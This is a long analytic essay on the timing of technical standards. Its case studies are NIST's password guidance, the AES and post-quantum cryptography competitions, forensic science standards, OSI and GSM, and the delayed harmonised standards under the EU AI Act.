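In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, had to advise government agencies on how strong a password should be. He looked for data to base his recommendations on, found none, and was under pressure to finish, according to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*. NIST (2004) released a public draft of its *Electronic Authentication Guideline* in January 2004 and the first edition in June. It was a guideline for federal agencies and not a consensus standard, but many companies based their own password policies on it.

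NIST needed to turn a password policy into a number. It used entropy, measured in bits. A password with H bits of entropy is supposed to be as hard to guess as a random choice among 2^H possibilities. This is easy to work out when a computer picks the password at random. For passwords that people choose, NIST borrowed from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had asked people to guess the next letter in a passage of English. The resulting rule gave:

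- 4 bits for the first character;
- 2 bits for each of the next seven;
- 1.5 bits for each character from the ninth to the twentieth, and 1 bit for each one after that;
- 6 extra bits if the policy required both capitals and non-alphabetic characters (a composition rule);
- up to 6 extra bits if the system rejected passwords found in a large dictionary.

An eight-character password scored 4 + 7 × 2 = 18 bits, or 30 with both bonuses. An administrator could use the score to calculate how many wrong guesses to allow. At the lower of the two security levels for passwords, an attacker's chance of guessing the password could be at most 1 in 1,024. A minimum length of seven characters gave 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities, so the system could allow 65,536 / 1,024 = 64 guesses.

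NIST acknowledged that the basis for this was weak. It called the resemblance between passwords and English text "a big assumption" and asked readers to treat the figures as a very rough rule of thumb. It also predicted that people would satisfy composition rules in the most obvious way, by putting a capital at the start and punctuation at the end. Administrators could still build the six-bit bonus into a policy, though they could do little with the caveats.

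The other hated rule, regular password changes, predates Burr's appendix. Security administrators had been expiring passwords since the 1980s. *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn't That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) attributes a 90-day limit to the appendix, but in its worked examples, passwords change every two or ten years.

### What stolen passwords revealed

The missing data eventually came from an attacker who stole 32 million passwords from RockYou, a company that made applications for social networks, and posted them online. In October 2010, Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues used the passwords to test NIST's formula in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*. They sorted five million of them by popularity to make a list of guesses, then simulated an attack on a separate million, making exactly as many guesses from the list as the formula allowed.

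| Minimum length | Guesses allowed | Success rate NIST would accept | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 characters | 64 | 0.097% | 3.21% |
| 8 characters | 256 | 0.097% | 6.04% |
| 9 characters | 724 | 0.097% | 7.19% |
| 10 characters | 2,048 | 0.097% | 7.12% |

With seven-character passwords, the attacker succeeded about 33 times as often as NIST intended. The result was worse for longer passwords, because the formula allowed many more guesses for each added character than the extra length justified.

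The underlying mistake was to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. If they were, 65,536 guesses would be enough to find every seven-character password, but in the experiment 50,000 guesses found just over a quarter of them. The formula therefore overestimated the strength of popular passwords, which were guessed almost immediately, and underestimated the strength of many others. Weir and colleagues concluded that changing the number of bits per character could not fix the formula.

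People also followed composition rules as predictably as NIST had expected. In passwords containing a capital, 89% of the seven-letter strings were all capitals or had only the first letter capitalised. By adding a "1" to the end of each guess, an attacker could crack 11% of the passwords of at least seven characters that mixed digits with other characters.

RockYou's users had little to protect, and people may choose better passwords at work. The table also leaves out the dictionary check, which NIST required at the higher security level, so Weir and colleagues repeated the test with a list of 50,000 banned passwords. The list helped a lot, but at the higher level the attacker still succeeded 0.058% of the time, above the limit of 0.0061%.

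### Guessing the new password from the old one

At the same conference, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter published what they believed was the first measurement of whether password expiry works (*The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, 2010). Expiry is meant to shut out an intruder who has learned a password, so it fails if the intruder can guess the next one.

The researchers' university made people change passwords every three months, and it gave the researchers scrambled copies of 51,141 old passwords from 10,374 closed accounts. They cracked as many as they could, then wrote a program that took one of a person's old passwords and tried small changes, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2", starting with the most successful kinds of change.

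With unlimited guesses, the program worked out a later password from an earlier one in 41% of accounts, taking under three seconds each on average. With five guesses, as on a website that locks people out, it succeeded in 13% of accounts, and with ten guesses in 18%.

These percentages cover the 7,752 accounts for which the researchers had cracked a usable password, and the owners of the other accounts may have been more careful. If the program had failed on all the others, it would still have succeeded on about 31% of the total. Expiry had some value, since it kept the intruder out of most accounts. Zhang and colleagues had no data from a similar system without expiry, and could not tell whether frequent changes also led people to choose weaker passwords.

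### Seven years from refutation to correction

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2004 | NIST publishes the guideline |
| October 2010 | Two studies test the strength estimates and password expiry |
| December 2011 | NIST revises the guideline but keeps the appendix |
| August 2013 | NIST revises it again and reprints the strength table |
| June 2017 | NIST advises against composition rules and routine expiry |
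| July 2025 | NIST forbids both |

The 2011 revision lengthened the document from 54 pages to 109, as Morgan noted on a mailing list (*Password scheme design tool*, 2011). NIST still wrote in the 2013 edition that "we do not have much data on the passwords users choose", almost three years after Weir and colleagues published their results.

NIST (2017) reversed the advice six years and eight months after the two studies. The British government had published similar guidance in 2015, according to Bentham's Gaze, an information security blog. Burr, by then retired, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he regretted much of what he had done.

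The change from "should not" to "shall not" came eight years later, in the revision of *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025). Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a password that is the only protection for an account must have at least 15 characters, the system must check it against a list of common and stolen passwords, and the user has to change it only if there is evidence that someone else has it. *Strength of Passwords* explains that NIST dropped composition rules because studies of breached databases showed that they helped less than people had thought, while making passwords much harder to use and remember.

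The history of password rules supports the warning in NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards. The drafters wrote the rules before the science could support them, and the rules were partly counterproductive, which is one of the three failures the plan names. But the plan's remedy, waiting for the science, would have been hard to apply, because administrators would not share their users' passwords when NIST wanted data in 2004. NIST would have had to wait for a large theft to make the data available, and agencies needed some rule in the meantime.

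NIST's handling of the document after 2010 is harder to excuse, because it revised the document twice and kept the refuted table even though the evidence was public. More research before publication would not have prevented this, but a commitment to review the appendix when real data appeared might have.

### Encryption, with the attacks first

NIST chose its encryption algorithms very differently. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which it issued in 1977, used a 56-bit key, so an attacker could find the key by trying about 72 quadrillion possibilities. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

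By then NIST was looking for a successor and had asked cryptographers anywhere in the world to submit designs for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). They had to publish every detail of their designs, and everyone else could try to break them. NIST used the same approach in 2016 to find algorithms that would withstand a quantum computer. A large enough one could break the public-key methods that protect most internet connections.

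| Stage | AES | Post-quantum algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Call for candidates | September 1997 | December 2016 |
| Submissions | 21 | 82 |
| First round | 15 | 69 |
| Second round | 5 | 26 |
| Third round | – | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| First selection | 1 design, October 2000 | 4 designs, July 2022 |
| First standards | November 2001 | August 2024 |

The AES competition used public attack to test whether a cipher was ready to become a standard, because nobody can prove outright that a practical cipher is secure. Cryptographers come to trust a design when many capable people have tried to break it and failed. Some AES candidates failed quickly. When Deutsche Telekom's team presented its cipher, MAGENTA, at the first conference, cryptographers in the audience found a weakness during the session.

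Researchers also learned from partial attacks. A cipher of this kind scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers first attack versions with some rounds removed. The number of rounds beyond those they can break is a rough safety margin. The winning design, Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, has ten rounds in its 128-bit version. In 2000, the best attacks reached seven rounds and were far too slow to use. In 2011, Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger published an attack on all ten in *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, but it was only about four times faster than trying every key and would still take far longer than the age of the universe.

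NIST's AI plan cites an estimate that AES produced $250 billion in benefits. The estimate comes from a study that NIST commissioned and published in 2018, which extrapolated from a survey to the whole economy. Much of that benefit comes from everyone using the same sound cipher, and any of the other four finalists might have provided most of it. Estimating what the years of testing were worth would require knowing how likely NIST was to have picked a weak cipher without that testing.

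### How SIKE failed

The post-quantum competition offers better evidence on that question, because two strong candidates were broken late in the process. One was Rainbow, a digital signature method and one of the seven finalists. In February 2022, Ward Beullens's paper *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* showed how to forge its signatures.

The other was SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key. In July 2022 NIST announced its first four selections and kept SIKE for another round of study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*. SIKE was based on SIDH, and their program recovered a key for the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. The attack relied on a theorem about curves that Ernst Kani had published in 1997.

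NIST had not standardised either algorithm, so the two failures did little harm. If it had chosen in 2019, when both were still candidates, it might have issued a broken standard, and companies would have had to replace it in millions of devices.

SIKE also shows that a scheme can survive years of scrutiny and still be insecure. Researchers had known the underlying scheme since 2011, but for eleven years nobody noticed that a theorem from another part of mathematics would break it. As another precaution, NIST chose algorithms that don't all depend on the same kind of mathematics. Three of its four selections rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while the fourth relies on hash functions, which are older and better understood. In March 2025, NIST chose HQC as a backup with a different mathematical basis.

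### What the years of waiting cost

During the AES competition, waiting did fairly little harm because organisations had a stopgap. They could apply DES three times with different keys, a method called Triple DES, which NIST approved in 1999. Triple DES was secure enough but slow, especially in software, so the main drawback of waiting was the extra computing time, except for organisations that kept using plain DES.

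Waiting for post-quantum standards has a less visible cost. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and keep them until a quantum computer can read them. The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the problem to an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years it takes to switch to new algorithms, and z the years until a suitable quantum computer exists. Some secrets will be exposed if:

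x + y > z

Suppose medical records must stay secret for 15 years, the switch to new encryption takes 10 years, and a computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 20. Because 15 + 10 is more than 20, records sent in the last five years of the switch will become readable before their 15 years are up. If the standard and the end of the switch both come three years later, the exposed period grows to eight years. Nobody knows when such a computer will arrive, so nobody can say whether the seven years and eight months between the call and the first standards did any harm.

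Some companies reduced this drawback by starting early while keeping existing protection in place. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, tested SIKE on real internet connections. They combined it with an established method, so an eavesdropper would have to break both. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, the established method still protected those connections against ordinary computers.

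### Attacks found with AI

AI-assisted cryptanalysis adds a new kind of attacker, and an algorithm's record of withstanding attacks by human experts is weaker evidence about what such an attacker might find. The attack that broke SIKE relied on a link between two distant areas of mathematics, the kind of connection that a system with wide knowledge of the literature might be good at spotting.

An attack gives reason to distrust a standard only if it weakens the mathematical problem that standard relies on. The older RSA method relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, but AES and the post-quantum algorithms do not. A faster way to break short RSA keys would therefore be a reason to move to the new standards sooner, without casting doubt on their security. A practical attack on AES or on a lattice algorithm at its recommended key size would be far more serious, whoever found it,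 and NIST would then have to rely on its backups.

### When NIST ignored the attack

The competitions worked partly because NIST acted on what the attackers found. It was slower to act on a warning about Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that it published in 2006 without a competition. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the method's constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. NIST did not advise against using the method until September 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency had planted such a back door.

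That delay was about six years, close to the delay over passwords. In both cases outside researchers published the findings, and nothing obliged NIST to respond. During a competition, NIST could not easily ignore an attack, because it had to explain publicly why it kept or eliminated each candidate.

An AI standards committee could borrow part of this method by inviting people to game a proposed test before adopting it. But the results would be harder to judge, because people may disagree about whether an AI system's answer was harmful, whereas anyone can check whether a cryptographic attack recovers the key. A competition also needs at least one candidate that survives. If attackers can eventually defeat every AI safeguard, the committee may be able to rank the candidates but cannot declare any of them ready.

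### Vacuous standards in forensic science

Forensic laboratories compare fingerprints, bullets, shoe marks and voices, and their conclusions can send people to prison. In 2009 *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a report by a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, stated that no method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person with a high degree of certainty. In 2014 NIST set up an organisation called OSAC to help produce better standards.

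In *Vacuous standards – Subversion of the OSAC standards-development process* (2020), Geoffrey Stewart Morrison, Cedric Neumann and Patrick Henry Geoghegan argued that some forensic science standards were worthless. They said these standards contained few requirements, mostly vague ones, which a laboratory could meet with little effort. Their main criticism was that a laboratory could comply fully and still not produce scientifically valid results.

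For example, a hypothetical standard for comparing voices requires each laboratory to "conduct a validation study and document the outcome". A laboratory that tests its method on ten pairs of clear studio recordings, gets three wrong and documents this has complied. The standard does not specify how many pairs to test, whether the recordings should resemble the noisy telephone calls that occur in real cases, or how many errors are too many.

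Forensic scientists know how to measure examiners' error rates. In a 2011 study of fingerprints by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints whose true origin the researchers knew. The examiners wrongly matched prints from different people in 0.1% of cases and missed 7.5% of the true matches. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology used this study and a smaller one to estimate how often examiners make false matches. It concluded that, allowing for chance, the rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on the first study and 1 in 18 based on the second. A standard could require such a study and make laboratories report the error rate in court.

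Standards bodies can reasonably defend a first edition with modest requirements. It gives every laboratory a common minimum, and a laboratory that has never tested its methods will learn something from even a small study. Requiring large studies from the start might exclude small laboratories and specialities with few practitioners. Committees can tighten the text later. They also work by consensus, so a draft that is too demanding for the practitioners on the committee may never be published.

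This answer assumes everyone understands that such a standard is only a beginning, and courts may not. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a federal judge deciding whether to admit scientific evidence may consider whether standards control the technique. A vacuous standard can therefore make an untested method look more reliable. A modest first edition may also remove the pressure to write a second.

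NIST expects AI standards to become easier to implement as the science behind them improves, but the forensic case shows a weakness in this argument. A vacuous standard is extremely easy to implement because it requires so little science, so high adoption is no sign of quality. Forensic researchers already knew how to validate a comparison method, and the drafters could have put that knowledge into the text, so bad timing was not the main problem.

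### Two ways to build a network

In the late 1970s, computers from different manufacturers could rarely exchange data. In 1977, ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete plan for computer networks. It published the overall seven-layer design in 1984. Committees then wrote detailed protocols for the layers, many of them before anyone had much experience running them.

Meanwhile, a smaller group of researchers funded by the US Department of Defense had built the Internet protocols, TCP/IP. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the basic design in 1974, and the researchers revised it several times as they tested it. The Department's network, ARPANET, switched to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983.

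Governments backed OSI. From August 1990, US federal agencies had to ask for OSI protocols when they bought network equipment. But agencies could buy equipment that supported both OSI and TCP/IP and keep using TCP/IP, which already worked and connected them to more people. The US government dropped the requirement in 1995.

Worse engineering alone does not explain OSI's defeat. In 1985 a committee of the US National Research Council compared TCP with its closest OSI counterpart and judged that the two did essentially the same job. Parts of OSI also survived. The certificates that prove a website's identity use X.509, a format that came out of the OSI work on directories.

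David Clark, one of the Internet's designers, had a theory about when to write a standard, which Andrew Tanenbaum retells in his textbook *Computer Networks*. Clark pictured two humps of activity, the "two elephants", with a burst of research followed later by a wave of investment by companies. A committee should write its standard in the gap between them. If it starts during the research, it will standardise things nobody understands yet, and if it starts after the investment, companies will ignore it. Sometimes the humps overlap and leave no gap. Tanenbaum thought OSI came too late, because universities were already using TCP/IP by the time the OSI protocols appeared.

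OSI was thus both early and late, because its committees wrote the details before they had enough practical experience and finished after a rival had established itself. Asking only whether the standard came "too soon" would miss the late finish.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, the Internet's standards body, published rules in 1996 that made practical experience a formal condition for advancing a specification. Before a specification could move from the first to the second of three levels, at least two teams had to independently build working versions that could communicate with each other. If two competent teams read the same text and their products don't work together, the text is probably unclear. The government institutes that got different scores from the same AI model in 2024 did a similar check, but no formal AI standard depended on the result.

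### GSM and its early specification

European telephone authorities began work on a shared digital mobile system in 1982, nine years before anyone could buy the service. Most countries then had incompatible analogue networks, so a car telephone from one country was often useless in another. The new standard, GSM, originally took its name from the group that drafted it, the Groupe Spécial Mobile.

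Like OSI, GSM was a large system that a committee specified before a market existed, but it became the most widely used mobile standard in the world. One difference is that the GSM committee tested the riskiest part first. It compared several prototype radio systems in Paris in 1986, and it had the measurements when it chose the basic radio method the following year.

In September 1987, operators from 13 countries also signed an agreement to open GSM networks by 1991, and the European Community reserved radio frequencies for them. Manufacturers could invest knowing that there would be buyers for GSM equipment. A Finnish operator opened the first commercial network in July 1991, though most others had to wait until 1992 because approved handsets arrived late.

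GSM's designers kept its main cipher, A5/1, secret, so outside cryptographers could not test it before the networks opened. Researchers reconstructed the design in 1999. Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and David Wagner then broke it in *Real Time Cryptanalysis of A5/1 on a PC* (2000), when hundreds of millions of people were already using GSM telephones. By contrast, the standard's radio method, which the drafters had tested in the field, worked well.

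### Why OSI lost and GSM won

| Possible explanation | OSI | GSM | Does it distinguish them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee specified it early | Yes | Yes | No |
| Governments supported it | Purchasing rules | Reserved frequencies | Only in the form of support |
| Trials came before the main design choice | Few | Prototypes in Paris | Yes |
| It faced an established rival | TCP/IP | Incompatible national networks | Yes |
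| Buyers committed to using it | Agencies could keep TCP/IP | Operators agreed on a launch date | Yes |

The OSI and GSM committees both specified their standards early, so early specification cannot explain their different outcomes, and neither can government support alone. Two cases are too few to separate the three remaining explanations, but the presence of a rival is probably the most important. TCP/IP gave OSI's intended users a network that already worked, and each new user made it more attractive, as economic models of lock-in predict. GSM's customers, by contrast, had to buy a new telephone whichever digital system they chose.

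GSM's commercial success also does not prove that it was the best available technology. In the United States, operators could choose among several digital systems. One of them, CDMA, lets many callers share a frequency by giving each call its own code, and became the basis of the next generation of mobile networks, including Europe's. If every country had mandated GSM in 1987, engineers might have taken longer to learn how well CDMA worked on a large scale.

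### The standards nobody has counted

These cases are all famous, which limits the conclusions they support. People write about password rules because they annoyed almost everyone, and about OSI because governments spent years promoting it. Historians have little to study when a committee standardises something too early, sees that nobody uses it and quietly withdraws it, or when an early standard works.

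Suppose committees wrote 1,000 standards before the science was established and 1,000 afterwards, and 10% of each group failed. Timing would have made no difference to the failure rate. But an author could still fill an accurate book with the 100 failures from the first group to warn against haste, or with the 100 from the second to argue for speed.

Hindsight also affects how people classify each case. OSI seems premature partly because it lost. If it had won, people might now call its seven layers careful preparation. GSM's nine years of drafting would look reckless if the radio had failed.

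A proper test would start from a complete list, such as every standard that one body published in a certain year. Experts would rate the evidence behind each standard using only documents from that time, without knowing what happened next. Other researchers would then find out how many organisations adopted it, whether it had the intended effect, and how soon the body had to correct it. No known study has done this, so there is no reliable figure for how often standards fail, either when they come before the science or when they come after it.

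## How the European AI Act fared when the law came before its standards

The European Union passed a law that relied on AI standards before anyone had written them. In 2024 legislators set the duties of providers of high-risk AI systems and when those duties would begin, expecting standards bodies to supply the technical detail in time. The standards were not ready, and in July 2026 the legislators postponed the duties.

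### General duties and presumption of conformity

The AI Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring, and places many of its requirements on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Other high-risk systems are safety components of products that already have their own safety laws, such as AI used in robot-assisted surgery.

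The Act tells providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, what they must achieve but rarely how. For instance, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants therefore has to decide how to measure accuracy, on whose applications, and what score is good enough. It must also be able to defend those decisions to the authorities. A large company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

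A harmonised standard should remove much of this uncertainty. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal (known as citing it), authorities and courts presume that a company following the standard meets the corresponding requirements. The company has to show that it followed the standard, but does not have to justify each technical choice from scratch. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then typically prove that its own solution protects people at least as well, as Pouget explained in *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards* (2023). *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

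The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that a standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires each standard to have an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act. A company that follows a standard on record-keeping is therefore not presumed to meet the Act's accuracy requirements.

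The request covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. "Where applicable", the standards must contain objectively verifiable criteria and methods for checking compliance. They must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defined as good practice based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" and which need not include research still at an experimental stage. This is close to NIST's principle that standards should rest on established science, but the Commission also set a deadline that did not depend on whether such findings existed.

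In their online guide *Standard Setting* (2022, updated 2025), Pouget, Holtman and Emborg doubt that the standards will contain many numerical limits and expect them to describe procedures that depend on expert judgement instead. A food standard can set a maximum lead content because laboratories have decades of experience with the same kinds of food, whereas the Act covers a much wider range of products, most of them new.

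### Two missed deadlines and an emergency procedure

CEN and CENELEC write these standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. It first met in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards by 30 April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The final text of the Act appears in the Official Journal |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
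| April 2025 | They miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission replaces the request and sets a deadline of 31 August 2025 |
| August 2025 | They miss that deadline too |
| October 2025 | They adopt emergency measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | Legislators postpone the high-risk duties, and CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites that standard in the Official Journal |

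The August deadline for the standards was never realistic. The Commission adopted the new request on 23 June 2025, ten weeks before that deadline, and gave CEN and CENELEC two months to send an updated work plan, so the plan was due only about a week before the standards.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure, as *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would still see each draft and make final comments, and the public consultation, known as the enquiry, would go ahead as usual. But if the enquiry went well, the boards would skip the formal vote that normally follows.

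The formal vote gives the committee a reason to deal with comments from the enquiry, because a country whose objections it rejects may vote no. Without the vote, the committee leaves the comments for the next version, which JTC 21 promised to start preparing immediately after publication. A company could therefore gain a presumption of conformity by following a text with faults that reviewers had already pointed out. If the committee keeps its promise, it may soon fix those faults, but companies will have to adapt to two versions in quick succession.

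Even with these measures, the standards might not be ready by the end of 2026. According to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, several were later expected only by April 2027. The Commission's request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission would have to extend or replace the request to cover them.

### The first standard to arrive

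CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026, a quality management standard, on 12 July 2026. The Commission published the standard's reference in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, and announced the publication five days later, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports.

EN 18286 is a process standard. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it sets requirements for how AI providers define, run and maintain a quality management system. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and reporting serious incidents.

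An auditor could confirm that the company with the job-ranking tool has a testing procedure and follows it, even if the test is poor. A certificate for the management system would therefore be weak evidence of how well the tool ranks applicants.

On 21 October 2026 this was still the only cited standard. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated that day, describes the rest as under development. They include the standards on accuracy, robustness, data and risk management, which matter most for judging whether a particular system is safe.

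### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026, less than a month before most high-risk duties would have taken effect.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

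The preamble gives two main reasons for changing the date. Standards and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for checking compliance. Keeping the original date would have risked a large rise in costs and jeopardized the duties' effective start. The preamble does not list immature science as a reason. Better standards alone would not have solved the problem, because a company that needs an outside body to assess its product cannot comply until one has been approved.

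In November 2025, the Commission originally proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council made those the actual start dates. Waiting until standards or other support are available protects companies from having to guess what a requirement means. It would also have given companies that disliked the duties a reason to draft standards slowly, and companies supply most of the people on standards committees. A fixed date removes that incentive, but the standards may again not be ready in time.

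Pouget, Holtman and Emborg think companies should ideally have the standards about a year before they must comply, which for the listed uses means by December 2026. EN 18286 was cited three months after it was adopted. If CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard in April 2027 and the Commission again takes three months to cite it, companies will have about five months to prepare rather than the ideal year.

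Postponement also has a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties begin. A provider can keep selling the same model as long as its design does not change significantly. A job-ranking tool first sold in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2030 without meeting the requirements. Under the original date, only tools that reached the market before August 2026 could have qualified. Many systems will lose the exemption because AI products change often, but the exemption also gives providers a reason not to redesign them.

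### Pouget's forecast

Pouget, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment who had published technical papers on verifying AI systems, predicted trouble with the standards in January 2023, four months before the Commission formally requested them. Pouget argued that nobody knew how to make neural networks behave reliably, or even how to test whether they did. An image classifier may learn to recognise the background of a photograph instead of the object in it. Researchers did not discover that networks relied on patterns too faint for people to see until someone thought to test for them. OpenAI's staff had tried to stop ChatGPT from producing dangerous content, but users found ways round the restrictions within hours.

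A standard can only require tests that someone has thought of, so Pouget expected any set of tests for accuracy or robustness to have serious gaps. Requirements for human oversight and explanations could not easily replace such tests, because explanation tools were also unreliable. But Pouget thought imperfect tests might be enough for narrow, low-risk uses, and that standards for monitoring and record-keeping would be invaluable.

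From this Pouget derived three possible outcomes:

- The standards would be weak, relying on flawed tests that let dangerous systems through. Pouget thought this might be the most likely result if the Commission left everything to the standards bodies.
- The standards would be unhelpful or unfinished. Assessors and authorities would have to judge each system individually, which would be slow, expensive and inconsistent.
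- The EU would accept that some systems could not meet its requirements and keep them off the market until people understood them better.

As of December 2026, the situation is unresolved. Legislators postponed the law, which was not on Pouget's list, before authorities had to judge anyone. As a result, the confusion Pouget expected has not happened.

It is too early to say whether the standards will be weak. The Commission has cited none on accuracy or robustness, and EN 18286 is a poor test of the prediction because Article 17 itself requires a management system. Pouget expected outside consultants to reject vague drafts, but the Commission decided to assess the AI standards itself. Its staff attend the committee's meetings, and it reviews the substance of each published standard before citing it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The strictness of that review will matter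 a great deal for accuracy and robustness, where "objectively verifiable" criteria are hard to write.

The EU has let providers sell most high-risk systems for longer without meeting the new duties, rather than keeping untestable products off the market. It was much stricter about AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not sell a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. No harmonised standard defines these words. Under the amendment's preamble, safeguards can include filters and training the model to refuse, and they should match the state of the art and demonstrably work. Legislators let a vague duty apply at once when they considered the harm serious and the product of little value.

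### Competing explanations for the delay

Pouget predicted that the standards would be unfinished because the science was missing. They could be unfinished for other reasons, in which case the forecast was right but provides little support for the argument behind it.

Officials have partly endorsed the scientific explanation. The Commission's 2025 request called the subject "technically complex and novel". JTC 21 told national delegations much the same in a September 2025 presentation (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025), adding that consensus takes time and that many of its experts had never drafted a standard. Both organisations were responsible for the delay, so they had reason to prefer complexity to poor planning as an explanation.

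Immature science cannot have been the only cause of the delay, and was probably not the main one, because standards that need little new science were also late. Engineers have for decades kept automatic logs of what computer systems do, but the Commission had cited no AI standard on logging by October 2026. Even EN 18286, which could draw on a long tradition of quality management standards, came more than 14 months after the first deadline.

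The late legal text is one possible cause of the delay. The Commission requested standards in May 2023, while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the law. The final text appeared in July 2024, less than ten months before the first deadline. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 exactly two years after the final text appeared, within the 18 to 36 months that Roberts and Ziosi give for an ISO standard. Counted from the final text, the first standard was not slow, and the schedule was unrealistic. But the committee had been working since 2021, and the Commission said in 2025 that the scope and technical content of the standards should stay the same as in its first request. The changes to the law therefore explain some of the rewriting, but probably not several years of work.

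The committee's capacity and its procedure are harder to separate. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who write the drafts, so progress depends on how much time their employers or other funders will give them. The experts must agree unanimously, or at least reach consensus, before a draft can move on. During the enquiry, two countries may ask for opposite changes. The experts then have to compromise, reject someone's comment or leave out the disputed material. If they leave it out, the standard may no longer cover everything the Commission requested.

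European standards bodies have also been late in fields with much more mature science. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg give the examples of standards for the EU's medical device and radio equipment laws. The Commission evidently thinks the system needs reform. In October 2026 it proposed changes to speed up standardisation and give smaller companies a larger part in it, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

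The Commission did not request standards for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Instead, independent experts drafted a code of practice with comments from hundreds of organisations, and finished it in July 2025, about nine months after they started. The science of testing these models was at least as unsettled as the science of testing hiring software, so immature science does not by itself prevent a group from finishing a document. But a code is easier to finish than a standard because it applies to far fewer companies, gives no presumption of conformity, and does not need the agreement of national standards bodies.

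Disputes over procedure have probably mattered less. CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024, before a complainant questioned the Commission in early 2025 about transparency in the standards bodies and the mix of experts on JTC 21. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, describes this in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which shows that the matter was still open in November 2026. The emergency measures may have made the procedural problem worse, since they save time by giving the drafting to a small group.

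The most plausible account is that an unrealistic schedule and a slow procedure delayed all the standards, and that immature science is an extra obstacle for those on accuracy and robustness. The finished standards will give better evidence. If they specify tests that two laboratories can repeat, the committee mainly needed more time, but if they let each provider choose its own test, the committee will have left the scientific problem to the providers.

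The AI Act is a single case, so it cannot show whether a later deadline or a paid committee would have helped. It does show that a legal deadline is not enough to produce standards on time. It provides much less evidence about NIST's warning against premature standards, because Europe has not yet published the standards most likely to be premature. So far it has shown some of the problems caused by waiting for standards, which were worse because nobody had planned for the delay.

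### Who decides while standards are missing

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and when no standard defines the term, the provider is the first to decide what it means. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment. The company with the job-ranking tool would choose the measure, set the pass mark, run the test and declare that the tool had passed. An authority could overrule the company later, but only after investigating that product. Critics can therefore argue that a law without standards lets companies write their own rules.

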